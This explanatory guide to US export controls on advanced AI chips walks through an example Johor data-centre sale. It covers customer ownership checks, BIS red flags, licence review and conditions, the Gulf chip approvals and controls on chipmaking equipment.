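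Suppose a Chinese citizen founds a cloud company in Singapore, lives there and personally owns 80 per cent of it. The founder's nationality does not trigger the parent test, because the company is headquartered in Singapore and has no parent. If the founder holds the shares through a company in Shenzhen, that company is probably the ultimate parent, which would trigger the test. The test may also be triggered if the founder and all the engineers work in Shanghai and the Singapore office has only two accountants. The officer should therefore ask where the chief executive works and who can approve a large payment, and should not infer anything from a Chinese surname on the share register.

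The parent of a joint venture is harder to identify. If a Malaysian state fund and a Beijing technology company each own half of an operator, the share register won't settle the question, but the shareholders' agreement may show which side appoints the chief executive or has the casting vote. If the Beijing company has that power, the venture looks like a Chinese subsidiary. If power is evenly split, the cautious course is to apply for a licence or ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The officer should also check whether the agreement reserves computing capacity for the Beijing company, since section 744.24 could then require a licence whoever the parent is.

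In an investment fund, investors put in the capital and a management company decides what to do with it, so the officer should begin with the manager's headquarters and owners. The investors still matter if one of them supplied most of the money, can dismiss the manager or has special rights over the data centre. Many funds promise their investors confidentiality, but a law firm or fund administrator that has seen the investor register could instead certify the total share held by investors from D:5 countries and Macau, and whether any of them has control rights. If the fund refuses even that, the seller has an unresolved red flag.

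A reseller of cloud capacity can pass every ownership test and still give restricted users access. Since section 744.24 covers indirect access, the operator needs to know who the reseller's large customers are and where their parent companies are headquartered. The contract should put the same duty on anyone the reseller sells to. It is also sensible to ask for the reseller's files on a few accounts chosen at random, because a reseller that really checks its customers can produce the files quickly.

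### The red flags of May 2025

BIS's May 2025 guidance lists eleven red flags for advanced AI chips, in addition to its general list for all exports. The first is a customer that received no such chips before October 2022, and the second is a customer that did but has received many more since. Together they describe almost every growing AI company, so neither reveals much without other facts, such as when the company was formed. ALX Solutions was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it sold, according to Morrison Foerster.

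Several other red flags point to companies that may exist mainly on paper. The customer may have almost no online presence, or its English website may differ suspiciously from the version in another language. It may give a home address for an order far too big for personal use, or list an "office" that is really a law firm, a virtual office or a shipping company. Its address may match or resemble that of a company on a restricted-party list. Another flag is a freight forwarder or other firm named as the final recipient although it has no use for large numbers of AI chips. The list also includes purchasers with an address in a country for which a licence is required.

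An unknown installation address is also a red flag, as is a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent the seller cannot establish, such as a fund that does not disclose who owns it.

For data centres, BIS treats it as a red flag if the operator does not or cannot confirm that the site has the power, cooling and space to run the servers. A seller can check the power by multiplying the number of servers by the maximum draw of each. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 125 servers for Johor could draw about 1.3 megawatts before cooling. A site with a 500-kilowatt electricity connection could run at most 49 of them at full load.

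Under the guidance, sellers should also look more closely at data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of such servers, because these could train large models for Chinese companies. That figure is now a poor guide to which sites need attention, because a tenant can cross the November 2026 threshold with about one megawatt of H100s. Even a two-megawatt site may therefore need a licence.

The last red flag applies when a company that rents out computing infrastructure does not or cannot confirm that none of its users is headquartered in China. In the same guidance, BIS suggests a signed statement that the company is not giving anyone access to train AI models for parties based in D:5 countries or Macau. Many compliance departments presumably copied this wording into their forms, and they should now revise it. Section 744.24 covers running models as well as training them, so an operator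 could sign the 2025 statement truthfully and still need a licence.

### What a seller must do when one appears

In its "know your customer" guidance, BIS generally lets an exporter rely on what the customer has told it if there are no red flags and no other provision of the EAR requires more. The November 2026 rule limits this for chips, since BIS now expects sellers to examine their customers' ownership even when there are no red flags.

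Once a red flag appears, the seller has a duty to enquire about the use, the user and the destination. The enquiry should suit the problem. If the building seems short of electricity, for example, the seller needs the connection agreement with the power company, since another signed promise from the customer adds little. BIS recommends visiting the data centre or having an independent auditor confirm its statements. A customer's refusal to answer can be another red flag.

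If the answers resolve the concern, the seller can ship, and it should record what it asked and why the answer was good enough. If they don't, it should drop the sale or put all the facts to BIS in a licence application. It must not go ahead when it knows a violation has occurred or is about to occur. It also must not avoid finding out, as in Avellar and Grunewald's example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the chips for.

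Foreign operators have their own reason to cooperate. BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if the company broke no rule.

### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Before then, a listed company's subsidiaries could often keep buying.

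Kharon, which sells ownership data to compliance departments, explains that the rule follows the method the Treasury uses for sanctions. Stakes held by different listed companies add up, so a company is covered if one listed shareholder owns 30 per cent and another owns 25. Indirect stakes count as well. If a listed company owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns half of the Johor operator, the holding company is itself restricted, and its half share is enough to restrict the operator. The Treasury's method does not multiply the two stakes, which would give only 30 per cent.

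Below 50 per cent, a significant minority stake held by a listed company is a red flag, and so are shared directors or executives.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the one-year suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027. BIS says both that the suspension runs "through" that date and that it runs "until" it, so a careful exporter would not plan a delivery for that day. The rule returns automatically unless BIS acts again. Its text may also change, because BIS says it will consider the public comments on the rule in later rulemaking.

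The suspension of the Affiliates Rule has a limited effect on advanced AI chips, because the headquarters test already requires a licence if the listed company is the buyer's ultimate parent and is based in China. The rule would add more where the listed owner is based outside the D:5 countries, or where several listed companies hold stakes and none of them is the parent. It would also cover ordinary American goods, such as a data centre's network switches and cooling equipment.

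Meanwhile, an exporter must still ask who owns the customer, because it needs the answer for the headquarters test. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, advises tracing every customer's ultimate beneficial owners, wherever the customer operates. If an owner is listed, the exporter should ask whether the goods will go on to that owner, because the suspension does not allow anyone to supply a listed company through its subsidiary. Exporters with deliveries due in January should collect exact ownership percentages now.

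### How well do the checks work?

Avellar and Grunewald rate three ways of strengthening checks on buyers and users. They rate enhanced customer checks, which add deeper ownership research for high-risk customers, and independent audits of those checks as medium, meaning that a sophisticated buyer could get round them. They rate comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business as low, meaning that a moderately resourced buyer could get round it alone. The ratings are their judgement and do not come from tests.

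Exporters typically run enhanced checks with commercial software that searches company records, and it can miss an owner if those records are old or incomplete. It can also miss a well-made front company, which has real directors, proper accounts and no visible link to the restricted buyer. Because the check happens before the sale, it will not catch a customer that changes owners or passes the chips on later.

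An auditor can confirm that the exporter asked the right questions and kept the answers. If the front company's documents fooled the exporter, they may well fool the auditor too. Avellar and Grunewald's proposed scheme would also require exporters to report which customers had bought enough chips to need an audited check, and a dishonest exporter could leave some out. BIS could catch many omissions by comparing the reports with licences and shipping records. The scheme relies on accredited auditors, who do not exist yet.

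Checking whether the intended use fits the buyer's business fails because a front company can choose its business. A restricted buyer can set up or take over a cloud company, whose orders for servers will look normal. Avellar and Grunewald would use this check mainly in countries with a low risk of diversion, or alongside other checks.

Many of the front companies that prosecutors have described were poorly disguised. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people with sending AI chips to China through a Florida company called Janford Realtor, using fake contracts that named users in Malaysia and Thailand. A seller could have asked why an estate agency wanted AI chips. These are allegations, and cases that reach court probably over-represent careless smugglers, but they suggest that simple checks are worth doing even if a determined buyer can defeat them.

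### Cost and privacy

Companies can object that these checks take a lot of work, much of it spent on innocent customers. BIS estimates that submitting a licence application takes 29.7 minutes, which almost certainly leaves out the time needed to trace a Cayman Islands fund through four countries. Large chipmakers have departments for this work, while a small reseller may have one person. A cloud operator with thousands of tenants has the most to do, and customers may go to a competitor that asks fewer questions.

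The privacy objection is at least as serious. Cloud companies treat their customer lists as trade secrets, and ownership checks involve personal details of directors and shareholders. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down, on privacy grounds, a rule giving the general public access to registers of beneficial owners. Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced checks as "not invasive", a label they reserve for methods that use public or already reported information. That seems generous, since the names and percentages they want exporters to collect are often neither public nor already reported.

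Matching the checks to the risk can limit their cost. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve the deeper checks for high-risk cases and leave much of the searching to software. For an order like the one in Johor, worth tens of millions of dollars, several days of a lawyer's time is a small expense. An operator can also ask less of a tenant renting eight chips than of one renting 500, as long as it looks for small accounts that share an owner, a payment card or an administrator.

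The seller needs to know who the tenants are and roughly how much compute they use, but not what their data or models contain. An independent auditor could examine the tenant list and tell the seller only whether any customer has a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and how much compute any such customer gets. This would protect trade secrets fairly well. It would not help a shareholder who wants to remain unknown to everyone, and the rules leave little room for that in chip purchases on this scale.

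## Reviewing the licence application, including for government-funded projects

By January 2027 the Taiwanese server maker knows it needs a licence to deliver 125 servers to Johor, and it has a file on the buyer and the tenants. It now has to persuade BIS and three other government departments that the chips will stay in Johor and serve the customers in the file.

### From filing to decision

Applicants file through SNAP-R, BIS's online system. A foreign company can apply for a reexport licence itself, so the server maker doesn't have to wait for the Californian chip designer to apply. The server maker names the buyer, the consignee, the end user and any firm that handles the goods on the way. It also gives the servers' classification, quantity and value, and describes their intended use.

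Reviewers need the site, ownership, electricity and tenant details from the customer check, along with any red flag the applicant could not resolve. A description such as "cloud computing" is too vague. A licence covers only the transaction the applicant described, so a server maker that did not disclose that a tenant had a parent company in Beijing could not rely on the licence later.

BIS first checks that the application is complete and the classification is right. It then refers the case to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Executive Order 12981, signed by President Clinton in 1995, gives these departments the right to review any application. The order gives BIS nine days to make the referral and each department 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that misses its deadline counts as having no objection.

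If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee of officials. Its chair, who comes from Commerce, decides after hearing the others. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries decide by majority vote. Further appeals go to a board of cabinet secretaries and then to the president. Because Commerce can overrule the Pentagon at the first stage but has only one of four votes if the Pentagon appeals, both sides have a reason to bargain over conditions. Defense officials might drop an objection to Johor, for instance, if the licence barred all Chinese tenants.

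The whole process is supposed to take no more than 90 days. That limit excludes time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant, an end-use check or assurances from a foreign government, and a large data centre may need all three. BIS's average for all applications was under six weeks in 2023, but most of those were for much simpler goods. The server maker should expect the process to take months and make its delivery date conditional on the licence.

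BIS can approve the application, approve it with conditions, or return it without a decision because something is missing or no licence is needed. If it intends to refuse, it tells the applicant why and allows 20 days for a reply. A licence usually lasts four years, and a data centre's tenants can change completely in that time, so much of the protection has to come from the licence's conditions.

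### What conditions can do

The table gives conditions that BIS could attach to the Johor licence. The wording is invented.

| Condition | Possible wording | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | No more than 1,000 H100s, in 125 servers | Ordering extra chips to pass on |
| Named site | The servers stay at the Johor address unless BIS approves a move | Diversion within Malaysia or abroad |
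| Security | Guarded server halls, logged entry, separate administrator accounts | Theft and unrecorded access |
| Excluded tenants | No access for listed parties or companies based in D:5 countries or Macau | Unlicensed remote access |
| Reporting | Every six months, the serial numbers, their locations and all tenants with more than 100 chips | Changes after delivery |
| Inspection | The operator admits BIS officials or an approved auditor at seven days' notice | False reports |

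Licence conditions can be stricter than the regulations. Under section 744.24, the operator could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence for that service, but the exclusion in the table would forbid it to rent even one. An auditor therefore has to read the licence as well as the regulations.

The licence conditions also have to reach the people who can carry them out. The server maker holds the licence, but the operator in Johor controls physical access and user accounts. Under the EAR, the licence holder must tell the other parties in writing about the conditions that apply to them. If the operator's compliance officer has never seen those conditions, the server maker has probably already broken the rules.

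Some licence conditions are hard for an operator to work under. An operator could hardly run a cloud business if BIS had to approve every new tenant, so the invented reporting condition starts at 100 chips. A reporting condition is also weak without an inspection condition, because the operator writes the reports.

### The January 2026 policy for China

BIS's most detailed published conditions for AI chips are in its January 2026 policy on the H200 and similar products. The policy governs sales to China and Macau themselves, so it would not apply to Johor, but it is a useful model of what reviewers can ask for.

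On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow these sales in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Under the resulting rule, chips qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads and writes its memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, but Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, does not.

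The exporter must certify a long list of facts set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule. If the exporter neither provides the certification nor commits to supplying it before export, the application goes back to a presumption of denial.

**Remote users.** The exporter must list remote users from the eight places mentioned in the previous section and confirm that no listed party or military user will get remote access. The exporter also gives BIS the Chinese buyer's description of how it checks its customers. If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not transfer the weights of models trained on them to a user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. This condition is unusual because it covers model weights as well as chips.

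An independent laboratory must confirm the performance of the chips in every shipment before it leaves the United States, to catch any that are faster than the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It can test a sample from each batch rather than every chip.

The policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to go to America for testing before it can be shipped to China. A shipment straight from Taiwan faces the presumption of denial. An investigator who finds an H200 in Shanghai can therefore ask for the laboratory's certificate and the American export record as well as the licence.

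**The 50 per cent cap.** Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount that has gone to customers in the United States for use there. BIS's introduction to the rule describes this in terms of shipments, while the rule itself counts aggregate TPP. For a single model the two give the same answer. If a manufacturer has shipped 300,000 H200s for use in the United States since launch, up to 150,000 can go to China and Macau:

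300,000 × 15,800 × 50% = 2.37 billion TPP

2.37 billion ÷ 15,800 = 150,000 chips

Chips that an American cloud company bought for a data centre in Malaysia do not count towards the 300,000. A distributor that applies on its own would need the manufacturer's sales figures to do the calculation.

The exporter must also describe the physical security at the Chinese site and show that its American customers will not have to wait longer for chips. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule does not explicitly give BIS or an outside auditor a right to enter the Chinese data centre. The laboratory can establish what left America, but BIS gets most of its information about the users from the buyer.

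The policy also treats a Chinese company differently at home and abroad. An application to send H200s to the company in Shanghai gets case-by-case review, but the January rule kept the presumption of denial for the same chips going to its subsidiary in Johor. A company refused in Johor therefore has a reason to rent chips from a Malaysian-owned operator. When a similar order arrives from the same district under another name, reviewers should check whether the refused company would be renting the chips.

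### Approving a data centre in advance

Reviewing every shipment is slow when an operator buys chips several times a year. In October 2024 BIS extended its validated end-user scheme to data centres. Once BIS has approved a site, exporters can ship listed items to it under a general authorisation (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

The operator has to meet the security requirements up front, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It also has to keep an inventory log of the controlled equipment and report to BIS every six months. These logs and reports partly replace BIS's scrutiny of each order, and an inspector can compare them with the equipment in the racks.

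The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided validated end users into two categories. "Universal" validated end users, from the United States and its close allies, would have been able to build in many countries under one approval, while "national" ones would have needed approval for each country. Both categories depended on that rule, so operators can't rely on them now.

The status of the original 2024 scheme is less certain. A separate rule created it, but the AI Diffusion Rule rewrote its text, and repealing the rewrite does not necessarily restore the old version. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also amended part 748 of the EAR, which contains the validated end-user provisions. Before spending money on an application, an operator should check the current section 748.15 and ask BIS in writing whether it is accepting data centres. An exporter that sees "validated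 end user" in a sales brochure should ask for a copy of the approval and its date.

Approval can also be temporary. Miller & Chevalier note that BIS removed three facilities in China from the wider scheme at the end of 2025. A project that relies on advance approval needs a plan for applying for ordinary licences again if it loses that approval.

### What state money changes

If the Malaysian government pays for half of the Johor data centre, the server maker still needs a licence for the same reasons, because the chips are still going to Malaysia and the tenants and the operator's Malaysian parent company are the same. But state funding affects how BIS can review the project and what anyone can do if it goes wrong.

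First, government funding can affect ownership. A government that buys shares may become the ultimate parent, while one that gives a grant may own nothing. An officer also has to distinguish a ministry from a company that the ministry owns. The Emirati rule described below lets government agencies receive advanced AI chips without a licence but excludes state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees. A ministry in Abu Dhabi could buy the servers itself under this exemption, but a contractor it funded could not.

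Governments also have more to bargain with than a private operator. In the same rule, BIS mentions the Emirates' help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. By the time the application reaches the reviewing departments, the two countries' leaders may already have announced the project publicly. Officials can still shape the licence conditions, but refusing the licence becomes much harder.

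Government funding can make a project easier or harder to inspect. BIS needs the host government's cooperation to visit a foreign site, and a government that funds the project can require the operator to admit inspectors. It can also keep them out, perhaps because its own ministries store data in the building. Reviewers should get access terms in writing before the first shipment, while the government still wants something from them.

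Penalties may also take longer to enforce against a state-owned company, because it can claim sovereign immunity in an American court. Such claims often fail when the dispute concerns commercial activity, but Turkey's state-owned Halkbank, which US prosecutors charged in 2019 with helping Iran evade sanctions, took its claim as far as the Supreme Court. The United States can put pressure on the country instead. In its November 2026 rule, BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements or a downgrade of their export status.

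The funding government can itself hold back the next payment, reclaim a grant or replace the managers, and its national audit office may be able to demand records that BIS could not obtain directly. These powers are strongest if the funding agreement makes compliance with the licence a condition of payment.

### The Emirati approvals

G42 is an AI company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus there. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that G42 is developing the campus's central project, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, with several American companies.

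The chips needed approval from the Commerce Department, which came on 19 November 2025. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which most naturally means 35,000 each. Business Recorder put the value of 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion. Even at 40,000 TPP per chip, the figure for the slightly older GB200, 35,000 chips would provide 1.4 billion TPP, more than a hundred times the threshold for significant compute.

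Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not spell them out.

In July 2026 BIS replaced much of this arrangement with a list of approved recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) took effect on 10 July. It removed the Emirates from Country Group D:4. That change alone would have ended the country-based licence requirement, so the rule named the Emirates separately to keep it. The rule then exempted deliveries in which the consignee and every end user are on the list.

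The list covers government agencies, G42 and its cloud business, Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can apply to join, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. For the investment company MGX, BIS promised only to review licence applications favourably, so MGX's suppliers still need licences.

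G42 and Core42 will automatically lose their places on the list on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS says that they will have to apply to stay on it if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define this phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, incorporating in Delaware or selling a majority to American investors, and each would leave the Abu Dhabi government with a different degree of control. Exporters with deliveries due that spring should not rely on their own reading of the phrase.

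The entries for G42 and Core42 set no limit on the number of chips and leave the address blank. Chips that arrived under an earlier licence presumably remain subject to that licence's conditions.

The controls in part 744 of the EAR, which now include section 744.24, still apply to companies on the list. If G42 provided significant compute to a Chinese company, G42's suppliers could need a licence even though deliveries to G42 are otherwise exempt. BIS amended the chip licensing section again in November, so exporters should check the current text before using the exemption.

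Construction is well under way. On 8 December 2026 Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that the first two buildings, with a capacity of 200 megawatts, were complete. A finished building is not evidence that the chips have arrived, but it gives an idea of how many could fit. Humain's latest plan, for about 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts, works out at 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate:

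35,000 × 3.1 kW ≈ 109 MW

200 MW ÷ 3.1 kW ≈ 64,500 chips

The two buildings could therefore run nearly twice as many chips as Commerce approved for G42 in 2025. The July rule lifted the licence requirement and American companies may install their own chips, so the extra capacity is no sign of wrongdoing. But the 35,000 figure is no longer a reliable guide to how many chips should be on the campus.

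### The Saudi approvals

Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. It received approval on the same day as G42 and under the same unpublished requirements, but it has no exemption like the Emirati one. Hours before the approval, the company had announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about seventeen times the number Commerce approved.

TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that systems using AMD's MI355X chips were already serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". Humain's 27,000-chip plan with Nvidia is due to start in the last quarter of 2026, and large deployments are due from the middle of 2027. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

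These announcements describe capacity and plans, so an outsider cannot use them to count the chips delivered under the 2025 approval. That count would require the export filings or Humain's reports to Commerce.

Humain secured more state financing in November 2026, when it signed deals worth $667 million with the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund (Infra) (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). One state fund now owns Humain and another lends to it. An auditor should ask both funds whether they have seen the export conditions, because a lender can insist on compliance even without a board seat.

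### A European comparison

JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, is also publicly funded. A European Union body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, paid for about half of it, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid for the rest. It opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips.

Germany is not on the lists that trigger a licence requirement, and JUPITER's owners are European. The project could therefore receive chips totalling about 379 million TPP without the negotiations that preceded much smaller shipments to the Gulf. Governments paid for all these projects, but they were treated differently because of their locations.

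Section 744.24 also applies to the JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich. A Chinese company would cross the threshold if it had access to 760 of its chips, about 3 per cent of the total. Scientists apply for time on JUPITER through competitions, so the risk is probably low, but a research partnership with a Chinese company would need the same calculation as a commercial rental.

### Arguments for the Gulf deals

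Supporters' first argument is that projects abroad add computing capacity. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the United States is in a "compute marathon" with China and can win it by building both at home and with partners abroad. Humain's 50-megawatt customer is some evidence that American companies will use the capacity.

Whether exporting chips slows data centre construction in the United States depends on what is in short supply. If American companies have chips but cannot get electricity or planning permission, a site in Abu Dhabi lets them run chips that would otherwise sit unused. If chips are scarce, each one sent to Riyadh leaves one fewer for a site in Texas. BIS says its Emirati rule will not compromise construction in the United States but gives no figures to support this.

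There is better evidence for another argument, that licensing gives the government leverage over buyers. G42 sold its Chinese investments and began removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Humain still needs approval for most of the 600,000 chips it wants, so Commerce can hold back the next batch if the reports on the first are poor. G42's deadline in April 2027 may serve the same purpose.

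But leverage weakens as a project grows, because once American companies run important services from Abu Dhabi, cutting off the campus would hurt them as well. Approving chips in batches preserves more leverage than an open-ended exemption, so the Saudi arrangement looks sounder than the Emirati one in this respect.

Supporters also hope to spread American security standards, though this requires others to know what the standards are. Morgan Lewis reports that some Emirati companies have built compliance systems to meet US demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, and expects the Emirati rule to become a template for other countries. In Hancock's article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts while paying more attention to end-use checks.

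### Arguments against them

Critics worry that chips exported to the Emirates will be sent on to other countries. The Emirates are one of the world's busiest trading hubs, and BIS acknowledges in the July rule that illicit procurement networks could try to exploit the country's logistics and its new status. BIS keeps an export control officer there for this reason. In January 2024 the chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked Commerce to investigate G42's alleged ties to Chinese military companies, which G42 denied.

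Diverting chips from a flagship project to China would still be risky. A GB300 rack weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling, American partners work on the site, and a missing rack would be obvious in a count. Smaller state-backed sites with ordinary eight-chip servers and no American tenant deserve more of an inspector's time.

Remote use is the more likely problem because it doesn't require moving any hardware. Until section 744.24 took effect, any protection the Gulf deals had against it came from their own conditions. The section now covers large customers, but restrictions on smaller ones still depend on the licence. Humain's customers "beyond" the kingdom may all be harmless, but a reviewer would still want to know their names and where their parent companies are headquartered.

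The hardest objection to answer is that the public cannot see the terms. Commerce has not published the security and reporting requirements of November 2025, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exclude Chinese tenants, allow surprise inspections or require a count of serial numbers. Even the Middle East Institute, which supports the exports, wants Commerce to publish the requirements. The good reasons for keeping guard rotas and network diagrams secret hardly apply to a rule about who may rent the chips.

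US law generally stops officials from disclosing licence applications and licences, so a journalist who asks BIS for a licence's conditions will probably get nothing. The company may still show its licence to the project's funders. A ministry that funds a data centre can ask for a copy before it releases any money, and can use the grant agreement to give its auditors the right to see later amendments.

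## Chip factories abroad: equipment going in and chips coming out

A restricted company that cannot buy or rent advanced AI chips can try to have them made. It can equip its own factory, which takes machines that only a few countries produce, or it can get someone else's factory to make its design under another company's name. The United States tries to block the first route by controlling factory equipment and the second by requiring foundries and packagers to check the chips that leave their factories, and the two sets of rules use different tests.

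### Which equipment needs a licence

A chip factory builds circuits on silicon wafers by repeating a few kinds of step hundreds of times. Machines deposit a thin layer of material, print a pattern on it with light (lithography), etch part of it away and measure the result. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the most sensitive of these machines, mostly under classification 3B001. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended the licence requirement for them to all D:5 countries. Sending one to any factory in Macau or a D:5 country requires a licence, even if the factory makes only simple chips.

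For other goods, the licence requirement depends on the most advanced process in the building. An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even a spare pump, if it knows the item will help produce chips at an advanced factory in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS counts a factory as advanced if it makes any of the following.

| Type of chip | What counts as advanced |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | 16/14-nanometre process or below, or any non-planar transistor |
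| Flash storage (NAND) | 128 layers or more |
| Working memory (DRAM) | Memory cells smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

A name such as "14 nanometres" refers to a generation of manufacturing process, and no longer to the size of any particular part of the chip. Non-planar transistors stand up from the surface of the wafer, so a factory can pack in more of them. Through-silicon vias are vertical connections through a die that are used to stack memory.

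The current memory limits date from January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explains in its foundry due-diligence rule that it had taken the earlier limits from an industry roadmap, then found that they described a theoretical model and missed some of the memory that factories were actually making. A 16-gigabit chip with an area of 70 square millimetres holds about 0.23 gigabits per square millimetre, which is above the current limit of 0.20 but below the old limit of 0.288. A factory making such chips could therefore have become "advanced" that month without changing its products.

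An exporter that knows its goods will help produce chips in a D:5 country, but doesn't know how advanced the chips are, still needs a licence for listed chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology.

The test applies to the building, not the whole campus, so a company could order machines for an older plant and use them in the newer one next door. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, BIS added eight red flags for chipmaking in December 2024, and several address this risk. One is a bridge or tunnel joining the customer's building to an advanced factory. Another arises when an older factory orders a machine designed for advanced chips, and a third when a distributor without a factory orders equipment that the manufacturer would normally customise for its user.

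A factory's ownership affects licensing in two ways. For advanced factories in China, BIS has presumed denial of licence applications if the owner is Chinese and decided case by case if the parent company is in the United States or an allied country. The owner may also be on the Entity List, which brings its own licence requirement. A Chinese-owned factory in Thailand, for example, seems to fall outside the location test, so an exporter selling to one has to rely mainly on the restricted-party lists and its own judgement about whether the machines will stay in Thailand.

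#### Parts, upgrades and repairs

A chip factory needs spare parts, software updates and visits from the equipment maker's engineers to keep its machines running, and the controls cover all of these.

The January 2025 rule covers components specially designed for some classes of equipment. It also covers items that let an older lithography machine print finer features or align successive layers more accurately. An upgrade can need a licence even if the original machine did not, so auditors should read upgrade orders as carefully as orders for new machines.

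A separate restriction covers services. "US persons", meaning American companies as well as American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, generally need a licence to support advanced chip production in Macau or a D:5 country, even if every part they fit is foreign. When this restriction began in October 2022, American toolmakers withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory maker YMTC within days.

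BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company. These letters do not appear in the published regulations. If a toolmaker has stopped serving a customer for no visible reason, an auditor should ask whether the toolmaker received one.

#### Foreign-made machines

The Netherlands and Japan make many of the most important chipmaking machines, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of those that print the finest patterns. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the foreign direct product rule to this equipment. A foreign machine can now come under the EAR because it contains a single chip made with American technology, as almost every machine with a control panel does.

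BIS exempted equipment shipped from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. The exemption did not cover South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. A Dutch manufacturer can therefore need a Dutch licence to ship a machine from the Netherlands and a BIS licence to ship a similar one from Singapore. For a Japanese machine in a Chinese factory, an investigator should ask the Japanese government for the licence first, because BIS may have no record of the sale.

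The exemption also depends on who is shipping. For sales to Chinese chipmakers that BIS has marked on the Entity List, the rule covers companies with a Chinese parent wherever they ship from. BIS listed 16 such chipmakers in December 2024. A month later it extended the same treatment to any factory making advanced logic chips or DRAM, if the seller knows the machine is going there. A Chinese chipmaker therefore can't escape these controls just by putting a new factory in the name of a company that BIS hasn't listed.

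### The Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

Some of the largest advanced factories in China belong to companies from allied countries. Samsung makes flash storage in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash storage in Dalian. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, makes 16-nanometre logic chips in Nanjing. These sites all count as advanced, so without special treatment their suppliers would need a licence for nearly every American part.

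The Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC factories in China had special treatment as validated end users until the end of 2025. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end this status for the Samsung and SK Hynix factories on 31 December. It estimated that the change would lead to about 1,000 more licence applications a year, and said it would grant licences to keep existing factories running but not to expand or upgrade them. A few days later, TSMC said its Nanjing factory would lose the status on the same date.

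BIS then settled on annual licences. Samsung and SK Hynix received theirs for 2026 in the last days of 2025, and TSMC announced its own on 1 January. According to TSMC, the licence lets suppliers send controlled items to Nanjing without individual licences. An auditor checking a supplier should therefore ask for a copy of the factory's licence, because the supplier may not have its own. Before shipping anything in January 2027, the supplier should also have evidence that the factory has a licence for that year.

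#### What BIS can now see

Under the old arrangement, BIS approved a factory once and learned about most deliveries afterwards. American exporters declared the goods they shipped from the United States, and BIS could review the factory's records. The US government held far fewer records of machines shipped from Japan or Singapore.

A licence covers stated items in stated quantities, so the factory now has to tell BIS in advance what it expects to need. Suppose a memory factory with 200 etching machines asks for 15 more. If its maintenance records show that nine of the existing machines are wearing out, the other six requested machines look like an expansion, which BIS said it would not license. BIS can ask about those six before they arrive. Previously, it might have noticed them only on a site visit.

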